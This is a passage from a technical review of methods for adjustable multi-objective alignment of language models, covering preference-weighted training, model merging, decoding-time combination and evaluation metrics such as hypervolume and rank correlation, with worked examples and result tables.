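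The penalty can still help order outcomes correctly, because a larger weight always sets a higher target. But the rescaling formula determines the level of each target, which has little to do with what a user means by a weight. If the formula added 0.5 instead of 1, a weight of 0.5 would set the target at the average reward.

He and colleagues tested the two parts of the objective separately on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, for harmlessness and helpfulness.

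| Training objective | Hypervolume | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum and penalty | 10.91 | 0.96 |
| Weighted sum only | 6.33 | 0.56 |
| Penalty only | 1.87 | 0.02 |

The penalty clearly helps when training also maximises the weighted sum. If most of the penalty's targets are below average, that would explain the low hypervolume when it is used alone, but not why the control stopped working altogether.

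### What MOC achieved

The main comparison used Llama 2 7B, prompts from HH-RLHF and two pairs of objectives.

| Method | Hypervolume, humour and helpfulness | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness | Tau for the two pairs | Weightings tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 14.18 | 10.22 | 1.00, 1.00 | 11 |
| RiC | 6.69 | 9.26 | 0.78, 0.91 | 11 |
| Rewarded Soups | 6.10 | 8.91 | 1.00, 0.96 | 11 |
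| MORLHF (separate models) | 6.77 | 9.05 | 1.00, 1.00 | 5 |

Separately trained models match MOC's perfect rank correlation, but their test was much easier because it used five outcomes rather than eleven. A random ordering would be correct once in 120 tries with five outcomes and about once in 40 million with eleven. Having fewer outcomes also puts the separate models at a disadvantage on hypervolume, since an extra outcome can increase it but never reduce it. Testing MOC on the same five weightings would have made both comparisons fairer.

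MOC's lead over RiC varies a great deal between tests. He and colleagues also tested four random groups of weightings that were absent from training. For humour and helpfulness, MOC's hypervolume had been more than double RiC's, but with the random weightings it was only 2% to 21% higher (17.0 to 19.7, against 16.3 to 16.7 for RiC). For harmlessness and helpfulness, the lead grew from 10% to between 35% and 60%. He and colleagues warn against comparing these figures with the earlier ones because the random weightings cover less of the front. Covering less of the front would by itself lower hypervolume, yet MOC's figures rose for both pairs of goals. A different reference point may explain the rise, in which case the headline lead depends partly on where the researchers put that point.

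MOC ordered the outcomes correctly in all four groups for both pairs, while RiC's tau ranged from 0.6 to 1. These weightings lay between ones MOC had seen in training, so the test shows that MOC can interpolate.

Control was weaker with three objectives. When He and colleagues compared each weight with the reward for the same objective, MOC's tau was 0.83 for harmlessness, 0.65 for humour and 0.51 for helpfulness. RiC's tau averaged 0.33.

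The replies are less impressive than the scores. In one example, the question is how to get close to a crocodile without being bitten. With all the weight on helpfulness, the answer from MOC's model is to approach slowly or throw food. With equal weights on humour and helpfulness, the answer is enchantments and leather armour, and with all the weight on humour, it is a really big hat. The replies get funnier as humour gets more weight, but none of them is good advice.

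### Why a fixed distribution leaves some users badly served

MAESTRO, a method by Lee and colleagues, writes the weights in plain words, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and adds a short description of each objective. Its reward is a simple weighted sum. Its main change is how it samples the weights during training.

MAESTRO uses a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random weights that sum to 1. With two objectives, it has two parameters, $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, and the average weight on objective 1 is $\alpha_1/(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)$. Parameters of (1, 1) make all weightings equally likely, (5, 5) favours balanced ones, and (0.5, 0.5) favours those that put nearly all the weight on one objective.

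Training on weights drawn from a fixed distribution maximises the average reward, which can hide poor results on rarely drawn weights. Suppose good replies are hard to produce for 10% of the weights drawn. One model earns a weighted reward of 5 on the easy weights and 2 on the hard ones, while another earns 6 and 1. Their averages are 4.7 and 5.5, so training favours the second model even though it does worse on the hard weights.

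A developer who knew which weights were hard could draw them more often, but which weights are hard depends on the objectives. Lee and colleagues trained their model on HH-RLHF with each of the three fixed distributions above. (5, 5) worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness, where its outcomes were bunched together and none of the three distributions covered the hard weights well. MAESTRO matched or beat all three on both pairs. For harmlessness and helpfulness, it covered about the same range as (5, 5) with better trade-offs, and the gain was much larger for humour and helpfulness. This is good evidence for adapting the distribution, because the rest of the training stayed the same.

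### One update of the training weights

MAESTRO trains the model to do well on the weights where it currently does worst:

$$\max_\theta\; \min_{\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[J_w(\theta)\big]$$

Lee and colleagues call the part that changes $\alpha$ the adversary. The adversary starts with $\alpha$ at (1, 1) and updates it before each PPO update, using a batch of eight replies.

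1. **Collect replies.** Reply P has weights of 0.9 on harmlessness and 0.1 on helpfulness, and reply Q has 0.2 and 0.8. Q scores one point higher than P on both reward models.
2. **Compare the rewards within the batch.** Applying the logistic function to each difference stops reward models with large scales from dominating. P gets 0.27 on both objectives and Q gets 0.73. After weighting, the payoffs are $R_P = 0.27$ and $R_Q = 0.73$, with an average $b$ of 0.5.
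3. **Estimate the gradient for each parameter**, averaging over the $B$ replies in the batch:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{1}{B}\sum_j (R_j - b)\big(\ln w_{j,i} - \psi(\alpha_i) + \psi(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)\big)$$

Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, a standard function that appears when differentiating the Dirichlet formula. At (1, 1), the second bracket simplifies to $\ln w_{j,i} + 1$. For harmlessness, it is 0.89 for P and −0.61 for Q, which gives

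$$\hat g_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(-0.23)(0.89) + (0.23)(-0.61)\big] \approx -0.17$$

The same calculation for helpfulness gives $\hat g_2 \approx 0.24$.

4. **Update the parameters** by multiplying each $\alpha_i$ by $\exp(-\eta\,\hat g_i)$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the parameters become 1.018 and 0.976.

P did worse under a high harmlessness weight, so training now uses such weights slightly more often, which raises the average harmlessness weight from 0.500 to 0.510. PPO then trains the model on 64 prompts with weights drawn from the new distribution.

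The signal is noisy because the replies in a batch answer different prompts, so a low payoff may just reflect a hard prompt. Lee and colleagues describe the update as a heuristic and do not claim it follows the exact gradient of the objective.

A weighted reward can also be low because the goals conflict, even when the model needs no more training. With the earlier responses A (9, 2) and C (2, 9), the best weighted sum is 9 when all the weight is on one goal but only 5.5 at equal weights, so even a perfect model gets its lowest reward at equal weights. Lee and colleagues find much lower weighted rewards near equal weights than at the extremes and infer that the adversary concentrates on real trade-offs there, but a fully trained model could show the same pattern. Measuring how far the model falls short of the best achievable reward would show whether it needs more training, but finding that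 reward requires the separate training runs that MAESTRO is meant to avoid. Lee and colleagues also do not report how $\alpha$ changed during training, although this would help explain why the method works.

### MAESTRO's results and cost

The main results come from BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful prompts. The scores in the table are averages over five training runs. The costs are for harmlessness and helpfulness. The "worst reward" is each method's lowest weighted reward at any setting.

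| Method | GPU hours | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness | Worst reward, same pair | Hypervolume, humour and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 10.59 | 0.76 | 8.87 |
| Bone Soups (a variant of Rewarded Soups) | at least 18.78 | 9.48 | 0.41 | 6.98 |
| Rewarded Soups | 18.53 | 8.79 | 0.29 | 5.54 |
| Panacea | 20.37 | 7.72 | 0.32 | 4.46 |
| RiC | 20.12 | 6.60 | 0.02 | 4.55 |

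MAESTRO has the best worst-case reward, as expected from its training objective. Its lead in hypervolume is stronger evidence, because training did not directly target that measure. Panacea's figures come from a reimplementation by Lee and colleagues. They searched over learning rates, but Panacea's original developers might still get better results.

Training a separate MORLHF model for each weighting took 101.94 GPU hours, more than eleven times as many as MAESTRO. A single MORLHF run took about as many GPU hours as MAESTRO's whole training, so the saving comes from needing only one run. In the plotted results, MAESTRO matches or exceeds the separate models. A model trained for one weighting should do at least as well on that weighting as a shared model, so where MAESTRO is ahead, the separate runs had probably not reached their best results.

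Sharing one model can also make the penalty for moving away from the starting model too strong. With two objectives, each reward has an average weight of about one half during training, while a model trained for one objective gets its full reward. Lee and colleagues show that halving the penalty would correct for this if the model ignored its weights completely. Halving it improved MAESTRO's results, but Lee and colleagues also doubled the total movement they allowed from the starting model, which may account for part of the gain.

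Changing the weights can have little effect when the goals conflict only weakly, as the summarisation experiments show. In dialogue, the reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness agreed on which of two replies was better only 26% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For summary quality and faithfulness to the original post, they agreed about 44% of the time, so the two scores were nearly independent. With one of the two summary-quality scorers, MAESTRO gave almost the same summary at every setting, and even separately trained models differed only slightly. A developer can measure this agreement on the starting model's replies before training.

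### Changing the objectives in the prompt

Because the objectives appear in the prompt as words, a user can name ones the model was not trained on. Lee and colleagues trained MAESTRO on harmlessness and helpfulness, then changed the prompt to request humour and helpfulness. They also tried the reverse. The outcomes covered a range four to five times as wide as the starting model's on the same prompts. They conclude that MAESTRO learned to follow stated preferences in general.

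The test supports a narrower conclusion, because both pairs include helpfulness. The helpfulness reward favours detailed answers, the humour classifier favours brief, casual ones, and the harmlessness reward often favours short refusals. A model that learned to shorten its replies as the helpfulness weight fell could therefore do reasonably well on either pair. Testing the model on two new objectives, such as formality and reading level, would show whether it had learned more than how to adjust length.

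The starting model was also a weak baseline, a version of Llama 2 7B (released in 2023) that Lee and colleagues had fine-tuned on example replies. A much larger assistant from 2026 may follow a stated percentage without special training, so a developer should test prompting alone before building a control like MAESTRO.

### What the two sets of experiments have in common

MOC and MAESTRO have never been compared directly. For harmlessness and helpfulness, MOC's hypervolume is 10.22 and MAESTRO's is 10.59, but these come from different prompts and reference points, so they don't show which method is better. An ablation by He and colleagues suggests that the weighted sum alone gives poor control, yet MAESTRO gets good results without a distance penalty. Adding MOC's penalty to MAESTRO would be a simple test of whether the penalty still helps once training adapts the weights.

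Both teams mainly used Llama 2 7B and limited test replies to 128 tokens, roughly 100 words. He and colleagues also tried Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are similar in size. Neither team tested a language model with more than three objectives. MOC beat ordinary weighted training in a game with six objectives, but the game only involves choosing a path through a small tree.

Like He and colleagues, Lee and colleagues used small reward models in place of human ratings. MAESTRO still led when they rescored the replies with reward models not used in training, but this doesn't show whether a person would notice the difference between two settings.

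### Tolerating a temporary loss

Methods that require every objective to improve can stall when gradients conflict. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, argue that training sometimes has to accept a temporary loss on one objective to reach a better result overall. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus, reduces an objective's negative advantage whenever the other objectives gain. If $A_k$ is the advantage for objective $k$ and $S$ is the weighted gain on the others, it multiplies $A_k$ by

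$$m_k = 2\,\sigma(-S/\tau) \quad \text{when } A_k < 0 \text{ and } S \ge 0$$

In all other cases the multiplier is 1. Suppose a word has an advantage of 1 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, with equal weights of 0.5. The ordinary weighted sum is −0.5, so training makes the word less likely. With $\tau = 0.05$, the best value in Tan and colleagues' test, the harmlessness multiplier is almost zero, so the sum becomes about +0.5 and training makes the word more likely.

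The multiplier depends on the size of the helpfulness gain but not on the size of the harmlessness loss. Tan and colleagues expect the leniency to fade as training settles, but acknowledge that it could last a long time. Harmlessness did not suffer in their experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. An AI judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, gave the method 9.28 for harmlessness and 5.71 for helpfulness, compared with 8.87 and 5.18 for GAPO. A developer who needs a minimum standard of safety should still be wary of a rule that can allow a large loss in harmlessness for a small gain in helpfulness.

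The published algorithm takes fixed weights and doesn't give them to the model. The method might therefore replace the weighted sum in step 3 of the training procedure, but the experiments don't establish that it produces a single adjustable model.

### Letting a network choose the training weights

*Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) chooses the training weights separately for each prompt. A small network takes the prompt and outputs a set of weights, which the language model uses to write replies. The method fine-tunes the language model on the best-scoring 70% of these replies. It then trains the small network to output weights that make those replies more likely, while staying close to weights calculated from the reward scores. Users still set their own weights after training.

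In tests on Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, learned weights did better than random ones, while weights taken directly from the reward scores did worse. The results are published only as plotted curves, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

Meta-Aligner also changes where the weights enter the model. A small network converts them into a vector and adds it to the model's final hidden state, just before the model scores every possible next word. The vector depends only on the weights, so a given setting raises or lowers each word's score by a fixed amount at every position, whatever the question. For instance, it could make "sorry" more likely throughout a reply, but it can't directly make the word more likely only after a dangerous request. When the weights are in the prompt instead, they pass through every layer along with the question, so the same setting can affect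 different requests differently.

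## Combining separately trained models or steering the decoding

The methods described so far build the control into one model during training. A developer can also prepare a separate part for each objective, such as a trained model, a small scorer or a prompt, and combine the parts only when a user chooses a setting. Adding an objective then usually requires only one new part, but most of these methods use more memory or more computation for every word of the reply.

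### Averaging the parameters

Rewarded Soups, the method of Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, makes one copy of a starting model per objective and trains each copy on that objective's reward alone. When a user sets weights $w_i$, the system averages the parameters $\theta_i$ of the copies:

$$\theta_w = \sum_i w_i\,\theta_i$$

Merging produces a single model of the original size, so it generates each word as quickly as before. But each setting in use needs its own merged parameters, which makes it harder for a server to process requests with different settings together.

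Averaging doesn't generally work for networks trained from scratch. Rame and colleagues rely on copies of the same pre-trained model staying close together during fine-tuning. Their working hypothesis is that, on every reward $R_k$, the merged model does at least as well as the weighted average of the copies' scores:

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i w_i\theta_i\Big) \ge \sum_i w_i R_k(\theta_i)$$

If one copy scores 8 for helpfulness and the other scores 2, an equal mix should score at least 5. This held in their experiments. On two summarisation tasks, they also compared the soup with separate models trained for each weighting. They measured the area between each method's front and an ideal point, where smaller is better. The soup did worse on news articles (0.367 against 0.340) and better on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186).

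Those near-ties came from rewards for completeness and factuality, and Lee and colleagues later found that two similar summary scorers were almost independent. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict much more, and Li and colleagues' separately trained models completely dominated the soup on that pair.

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of how averaging models' weights can fail. An attention layer multiplies two of its matrices together, so reversing the sign of both leaves its behaviour unchanged. Averaging the original matrices with the reversed ones gives zero, so the averaged model doesn't work even though the two original models behave identically. Fine-tuning copies of the same model is very unlikely to produce this exact case, but the further the copies' weights move apart, the less reason there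 is to expect their average to work.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, show that averaging can also miss the best balance when nothing is broken. They use a model with two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and two rewards:

$$r_1 = -(x-1)^2 - (y-1)^2, \qquad r_2 = -(x-3)^2 - 4(y+1)^2$$

The best parameters are (1, 1) for $r_1$ and (3, −1) for $r_2$, so an equal soup is (2, 0), with an average reward of −3.5. The best point for equal weights is (2, −0.6), with an average reward of −2.6. The soup is worse because $r_2$ is four times as sensitive to $y$ as $r_1$, and averaging the parameters doesn't account for this.

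They fix this by training each copy on a mix of the rewards. If one copy is trained on 40% $r_1$ and 60% $r_2$, and the other on the reverse, averaging the two equally gives about (2, −0.58), almost exactly the best point. For $n$ objectives, each copy puts a share $\beta$ of its reward on its main objective and divides the rest equally among the others. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty for moving away from the starting model.) The merging coefficients $\lambda$ then solve $B\lambda = w$, where each column of $B$ is one copy's reward mix.

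With $\beta = 0.7$ and two objectives, equal user weights produce an equal average of the two copies. If the user puts all the weight on one objective, the coefficients become 1.75 and −0.75, so the method extrapolates beyond the two copies, whereas Rewarded Soups uses the model trained for that objective.

On HH-RLHF, Xie and colleagues report a hypervolume of 1.24 for helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 1.06 for Rewarded Soups. Some of the gain may come from an extra step that pushes the merged model further from its starting point, which Rewarded Soups lacks. All their evaluations used reward models or GPT-4, without human raters. Mixed rewards also make the method less modular, because every copy's reward includes every objective and adding a new one means retraining every copy.

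### Adding and subtracting preferences

Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, train two models per objective. One learns from the usual preference pairs and the other from the same pairs with the chosen and rejected replies swapped. The difference between their parameters is the preference vector:

$$\phi_{\text{help}} = \theta_{\text{help}+} - \theta_{\text{help}-}, \qquad \theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \eta_{\text{help}}\,\phi_{\text{help}} + \eta_{\text{harm}}\,\phi_{\text{harm}}$$

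The harmlessness vector $\phi_{\text{harm}}$ is built the same way. Each coefficient $\eta$ sets the strength of one preference. The coefficients need not sum to 1, so a user can raise both. A negative coefficient reverses a preference. As with soups, the merged model runs at normal speed.

Liang and colleagues trained the four models with DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF. They tested three base models, with both coefficients set to 1. GPT-4o graded helpfulness and harmlessness on 900 prompts each. The refusal rate is the share of harmless factual questions that a model declined. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with training times on eight H100 GPUs.

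| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refusals | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference vectors | 6.09 | 8.04 | 10.1% | 4 hours |
| Rewarded Soups | 5.81 | 8.60 | 18.9% | 31 hours |
| Safe RLHF | 5.94 | 8.44 | 21.2% | 19 hours |
| BFPO (DPO with a combined ranking) | 5.42 | 5.94 | 6.5% | 1 hour |

In the human evaluation, participants ranked replies from these four methods to sets of ten questions, half from each group of prompts. Replies produced with preference vectors beat the others 77.5% of the time on helpfulness, compared with 52.3% for BFPO. On harmlessness, they won 52.2% of the time, behind Rewarded Soups at 58.6% and Safe RLHF at 55.0%.

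The lower refusal rate probably comes from DPO. Rewarded Soups and Safe RLHF used PPO, and when Liang and colleagues built their own vectors with PPO, the model refused 69.8% of the harmless questions. A soup of DPO models would have been a better baseline.

The paper's closest test of this used only the positive halves of the vectors, each calculated as the preferred model minus the base model, as in the related method of alignment-vector editing. On the 8B model, including the negative halves as well raised the reward model's helpfulness score from 1.45 to 2.00 and its harmlessness score from 1.27 to 3.25. But the full vector is also longer. The two halves have a cosine similarity of about −0.7, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. If they are equally long, the full vector moves the model about 1.85 times as far as the positive half. Testing the positive half multiplied by 1.85 would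 show how much of the gain comes from distance alone.

Liang and colleagues varied each coefficient from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5, and the reward model scores changed smoothly in the expected directions. They also added new preferences to the 3-billion-parameter model without retraining the old vectors. Adding a vector for psychological counselling raised the counselling score from −1.92 to 6.49, but helpfulness fell from 1.39 to 1.04, and honesty fell from −1.17 to −1.86, below the base model's −1.58. A developer who adds a vector therefore still has to retest every old objective.

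### Combining next-word predictions

Shi and colleagues' multi-objective decoding (MOD) leaves the parameters alone and combines the models' predictions. The rule follows from the formula behind DPO for the best model on reward $r_i$, where $\beta$ is again the penalty strength:

$$\pi_i(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_i(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

For the weighted reward $\sum_i w_i r_i$, the same formula gives

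$$\pi_w \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i r_i\Big) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \prod_i \left(\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)^{w_i} = \prod_i \pi_i^{\,w_i}$$

The second step replaces each $\exp(r_i/\beta)$ with $\pi_i/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which equals it up to a factor that doesn't depend on the reply. In the last step, the starting model cancels because the weights sum to 1. The result is a weighted geometric mean of the separately trained models, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

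Suppose a helpful model and a harmless model each predict the first word of a reply, with illustrative weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

| Word | Helpful model | Harmless model | Geometric mean | After rescaling | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.285 | 37% | 43.5% |
| "Perhaps" | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.314 | 41% | 31.5% |
| "Sorry" | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.171 | 22% | 25% |

For "Sure", the geometric mean is $0.60^{0.7} \times 0.05^{0.3} = 0.285$. An ordinary average, which amounts to picking one of the two models at random for each word, ranks "Sure" above "Perhaps". The geometric mean ranks "Perhaps" higher because both models give it a reasonably high probability. A very low probability from either model therefore nearly rules a word out.

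The derivation assumes that all the models were trained with the same $\beta$. If one used half the penalty of the others, its reward would count double, and equal weights from the user would no longer give the objectives equal influence. The result holds for whole replies, but MOD applies it one word at a time. Each choice depends only on the words so far, so MOD can choose an opening after which the models' predictions differ widely. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this may reduce quality.

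MOD runs every model for every word it generates. Using small LoRA adapters on one shared model saves most of the extra memory, but each adapter still needs its own run. However, the models can have different architectures and starting points, as long as they share a tokenizer, which splits text into words and parts of words. With equal weights on three assistant objectives, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher than that of Rewarded Soups.

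Shi and colleagues also combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained for safety and one for general quality. With weights of 0.75, 0.10 and 0.15, the combination scored 45.1 on a coding test, compared with 41.7 for the coding model alone. With roughly equal weights it scored 22.0, below even the weakest of the three models, which scored 26.2 alone, so the models' individual scores did not predict the drop.

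### Guiding the choice of words

A small model that predicts how a partial reply will turn out can supply the foresight that MOD lacks. Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *MAVIS*, train one such value model $V_i$ per objective. At each step, the main model proposes its $k$ most likely next words. The value models score the reply so far with each candidate $a$ added, and the system adjusts the probabilities:

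$$\pi(a\mid s) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i V_i(s,a)\Big)$$

Here $s$ is the prompt and the reply so far. To train a value model, Carleton and colleagues have the main model finish partial replies in several ways, score the results with a reward model, and fit the value model to the average score. Replies from the unguided model rarely earn high rewards, so these first values are too low for promising partial replies. They then generate new replies with the guided model and train again, for up to four rounds.

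Adding up separate values can still overestimate how well a reply will balance the objectives. Suppose an opening can lead either to reply A from the earlier example, with scores of 9 and 2, or to reply C, with 2 and 9. If the penalty is weak, each value model predicts nearly 9 because its estimate is for a reply that continues in favor of its own objective. At equal weights, the weighted value is then about 9, although each reply's weighted score is only 5.5.

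On HH-RLHF, MAVIS produced a better Pareto front than MOD and Rewarded Soups, and matched or exceeded separately trained models. With equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, an AI judge preferred its replies to MOD's 56.5% of the time on a 7-billion-parameter model. The judge preferred MAVIS to MO-ODPO, the single model with weights in its prompt, only 35.5% of the time, although MO-ODPO responded far less well to changes in the weights. MAVIS's best helpfulness reward was 36% higher than that of PARM, which guides decoding with one larger model conditioned on the weights, and its best harmlessness reward was 22% higher. At equal weights, however, the judge preferred MAVIS to PARM only 52% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from a tie.

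The value models are small but run many times. With 20 candidates and two objectives, each word needs 40 evaluations of a 1.1-billion-parameter model, which takes about six times the computation of one step of a 7-billion-parameter main model. Processing the candidates in parallel keeps the increase in delay much smaller than the increase in computation.

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) uses value models without asking the user for weights. Its method, RMOD, looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable weights:

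$$\max_\pi\;\min_w\;\sum_i w_i V_i(\pi)$$

The minimum puts the weight on whichever objective is doing worst, so RMOD tries to improve that objective. On HH-RLHF, it had a better worst-case reward than every baseline, while Rewarded Soups and MOD did worse than value-guided decoding with fixed equal weights. On UltraFeedback, with five objectives, safety was the worst, and RMOD improved it with little loss on the others. RMOD has to solve an additional optimisation problem during decoding to find the weights. It suits an operator who wants no objective neglected, but it doesn't let a user choose an uneven balance.

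### Using prompts in place of trained models

A prompt can replace a model trained on one objective, because the same model behaves differently under different instructions. *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability* (2025) uses two prompts for each objective, one to elicit the desired quality and one to elicit its opposite. During decoding, the difference between the two predictions shows which words make the quality more likely, and the user's weights set how much each difference counts. The method needs no training, but it runs the model twice per word for each objective.

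Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, compare the predictions with and without an instruction $c_i$ such as "use concise language". The logarithm of the ratio serves as a reward for each word:

$$\hat r_i(a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a\mid s, c_i)}{\pi(a\mid s)}$$

This is the DPO reward formula with a prompted model in place of a trained one. MATO adds up these rewards over the reply so far, giving a total $\hat R_i$ for each objective, and shifts weight towards objectives that are falling behind:

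$$w_i^{*} = \frac{w_i \exp(-\hat R_i/\tau)}{\sum_j w_j \exp(-\hat R_j/\tau)}$$

It then takes a weighted geometric mean of the prompted predictions, multiplies it by the prediction under a prompt listing all the preferences, and refines the result in 80 small steps before choosing a word.

The reweighting can weaken or even reverse the user's priorities. Suppose a user sets weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the totals so far are 2 and 1. With $\tau = 1$, the value Luo and colleagues use, the weights become 0.60 and 0.40. If the totals were 4 and 1, the weights would become 0.17 and 0.83. A larger $\tau$ keeps the weights closer to the user's setting but does less to help a neglected preference.

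Luo and colleagues tested MATO on 945 questions, each with four preferences drawn from a list of 107. GPT-4o graded the replies from 1 to 5 on each preference. For Qwen3-8B, the average score was 3.66 with no preferences, 4.19 with the preferences listed in the prompt, and 4.30 with MATO, so most of the gain came from stating the preferences. The score on the worst-served preference rose from 3.23 with listing alone to 3.42 with MATO. MATO also gave better trade-offs between humour and helpfulness than listing alone when the researchers varied the weights on the two.

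MATO took 0.16 seconds per token, compared with 0.12 for MOD and 0.05 for RiC, which runs a single model. RiC needed 3.4 hours of training. If the timings come from the same hardware, the time RiC saves over MATO exceeds its training time after about 110,000 tokens, or a few hundred replies. MATO makes more sense when the objectives change too often to retrain RiC each time.

Another option is to change the model's internal activations. AlignEZ, for example, uses preference pairs generated by the model itself to find directions associated with better and worse replies, then shifts the activations accordingly during use.

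### When separate parts are worth the cost

The running costs differ more than the training costs. In the table, $n$ is the number of objectives.

| Method | Preparation | In memory during use | Model runs per token | To add an objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | $n$ models | One merged model per setting | 1 | Train one model |
| Bone Soups | $n$ models on mixed rewards | One merged model per setting | 1 | Retrain all the models |
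| Preference vectors | $2n$ models | One merged model per setting | 1 | Train two models |
| MOD | $n$ models | $n$ models, or one with $n$ adapters | $n$ | Train one model |
| MAVIS | $n$ small value models | Main model and value models | 1, plus $kn$ small runs | Train one value model |
| Contrastive prompts | Prompts | One model | At least $2n$ | Write two prompts |
| MATO | Prompts | One model | $n + 2$, plus 80 refinement steps | Write one prompt |

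These methods suit a company that adds objectives every few weeks, because a single model conditioned on preference weights may need retraining each time. If the objectives are stable and traffic is heavy, the single model is usually cheaper to run.

The prompt methods are the natural choice for a developer who can't train the model, but they need the model's probabilities for every possible next word. If a commercial service returns only text, or only the few most likely words, the developer can only describe the desired balance in an ordinary prompt.

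## Testing a control with benchmark scores

However a developer builds a control, the basic test is a sweep. The developer runs the model on the same prompts at many settings, say eleven, and scores every reply on every objective. The prompts should include ordinary requests, harmful ones, and safe ones that look harmful. The results should answer five questions:

1. Do the scores move in the right order as the setting changes?
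2. Does the output reach the requested level?
3. Does every setting stay near the Pareto front?
4. Do the results hold under judges that played no part in training?
5. Does anything else change?

### Order, range and the front

A control can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose two adjustable models get these average scores out of 10 as the weight on helpfulness rises. (The figures are invented.)

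| Weight on helpfulness | Narrow model: helpfulness, harmlessness | Two-position model: helpfulness, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0, 6.0 | 3, 9 |
| 0.25 | 5.2, 5.8 | 3, 9 |
| 0.5 | 5.5, 5.5 | 3, 9 |
| 0.75 | 5.8, 5.2 | 9, 3 |
| 1 | 6.0, 5.0 | 9, 3 |

The narrow model always moves in the right direction, but moving the slider from end to end changes helpfulness by only a tenth of the scale. The two-position model covers far more of the scale but offers no levels in between. A useful comparison for both is a fixed model that has no control and scores 7 on each objective.

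| Measure | Narrow | Two-position | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau for helpfulness | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Range of helpfulness | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Largest single step | 0.3 | 6 | 0 |
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | 35.4 | 45 | 49 |
| Hypervolume from (3, 3) | 8.4 | 0 | 16 |
| Average weighted score | 5.8 | 7.8 | 7.0 |

The fixed model has the largest hypervolume. It also beats the narrow model on both objectives at every setting, so nobody has a reason to use the narrow model, despite its perfect tau. Moving the reference point to (3, 3) reverses the hypervolume ranking of the two adjustable models. When testing MAESTRO, Lee and colleagues set the reference point just below the lowest score any compared method got on each objective. Adding one poor method to the comparison can therefore change every method's hypervolume.

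Published results also show that two methods can match in order but differ in spread. For humour and helpfulness, He and colleagues report a tau of 1 for both MOC and Rewarded Soups, but an average distance between outcomes of 1.44 for MOC and 1.01 for Rewarded Soups.

A slope measures range more directly. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) fits a straight line to a judge's scores at intensity levels from 1 to 7. The same calculation for helpfulness, over the full sweep, gives a slope of about 1 for the narrow model and 7.2 for the two-position model. A model whose score rose evenly from 3 to 9 would get a lower slope, 6, than the two-position model. Reporting the largest change in score between neighboring settings as well shows the two-position model's jump.

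Other common measures don't check whether the setting has any effect. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues point out in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) that an agent can ignore the user's preference and still score well. Expected utility, for example, takes the best available outcome for each weight, whichever setting produced it, so shuffling the settings doesn't change it. The average weighted score in the table avoids this problem by pairing each weight with the outcome of its own setting.

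De las Heras Molins and colleagues recommend calculating a separate rank correlation for each objective, between its weight and its score. Xie and colleagues use a stricter test, which counts a pair of settings as correct only if the scores on all objectives move in the right direction. In the five-outcome example that introduced the Pareto front, seven of the ten pairs pass this test if ties count as failures, although tau calculated from angles was a perfect 1.

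The plot should include fixed and separately trained models, as well as the starting model with an ordinary prompt describing the desired balance, so that readers can judge how far the control is from the front. A control that scores worse than the prompted model at most settings isn't worth training.

### Hitting a requested level

Whether replies reach the requested level matters mainly for target scores and limits, because a weight doesn't specify a level. CPO's tests graded replies on a different scale from the targets, so they show whether higher targets led to higher scores and how widely the scores ranged, but not how far each reply was from its target.

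Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Dosing*, measured the miss. They trained a network that shifts a language model's internal activations towards a described trait, such as sycophancy or humour. The strength of the shift has no natural unit, so they calibrated it:

1. Generate replies to ten questions at a range of strengths, and have GPT-4.1-mini score the trait from 0 to 100.
2. Fit a rising curve to the average scores.
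3. For a target of 60, use the lowest strength at which the curve reaches 60. If no strength does, mark the target as out of range.
4. Generate ten replies to each of ten new questions at that strength, and compare their average score with 60.

They requested 20, 40, 60 and 80 for seven traits, which makes 28 targets per model.

| Model | Average miss (95% interval) | Targets in range | In range, with coherent replies |
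|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.1 (5.4 to 8.5) | 22 of 28 | 19 |
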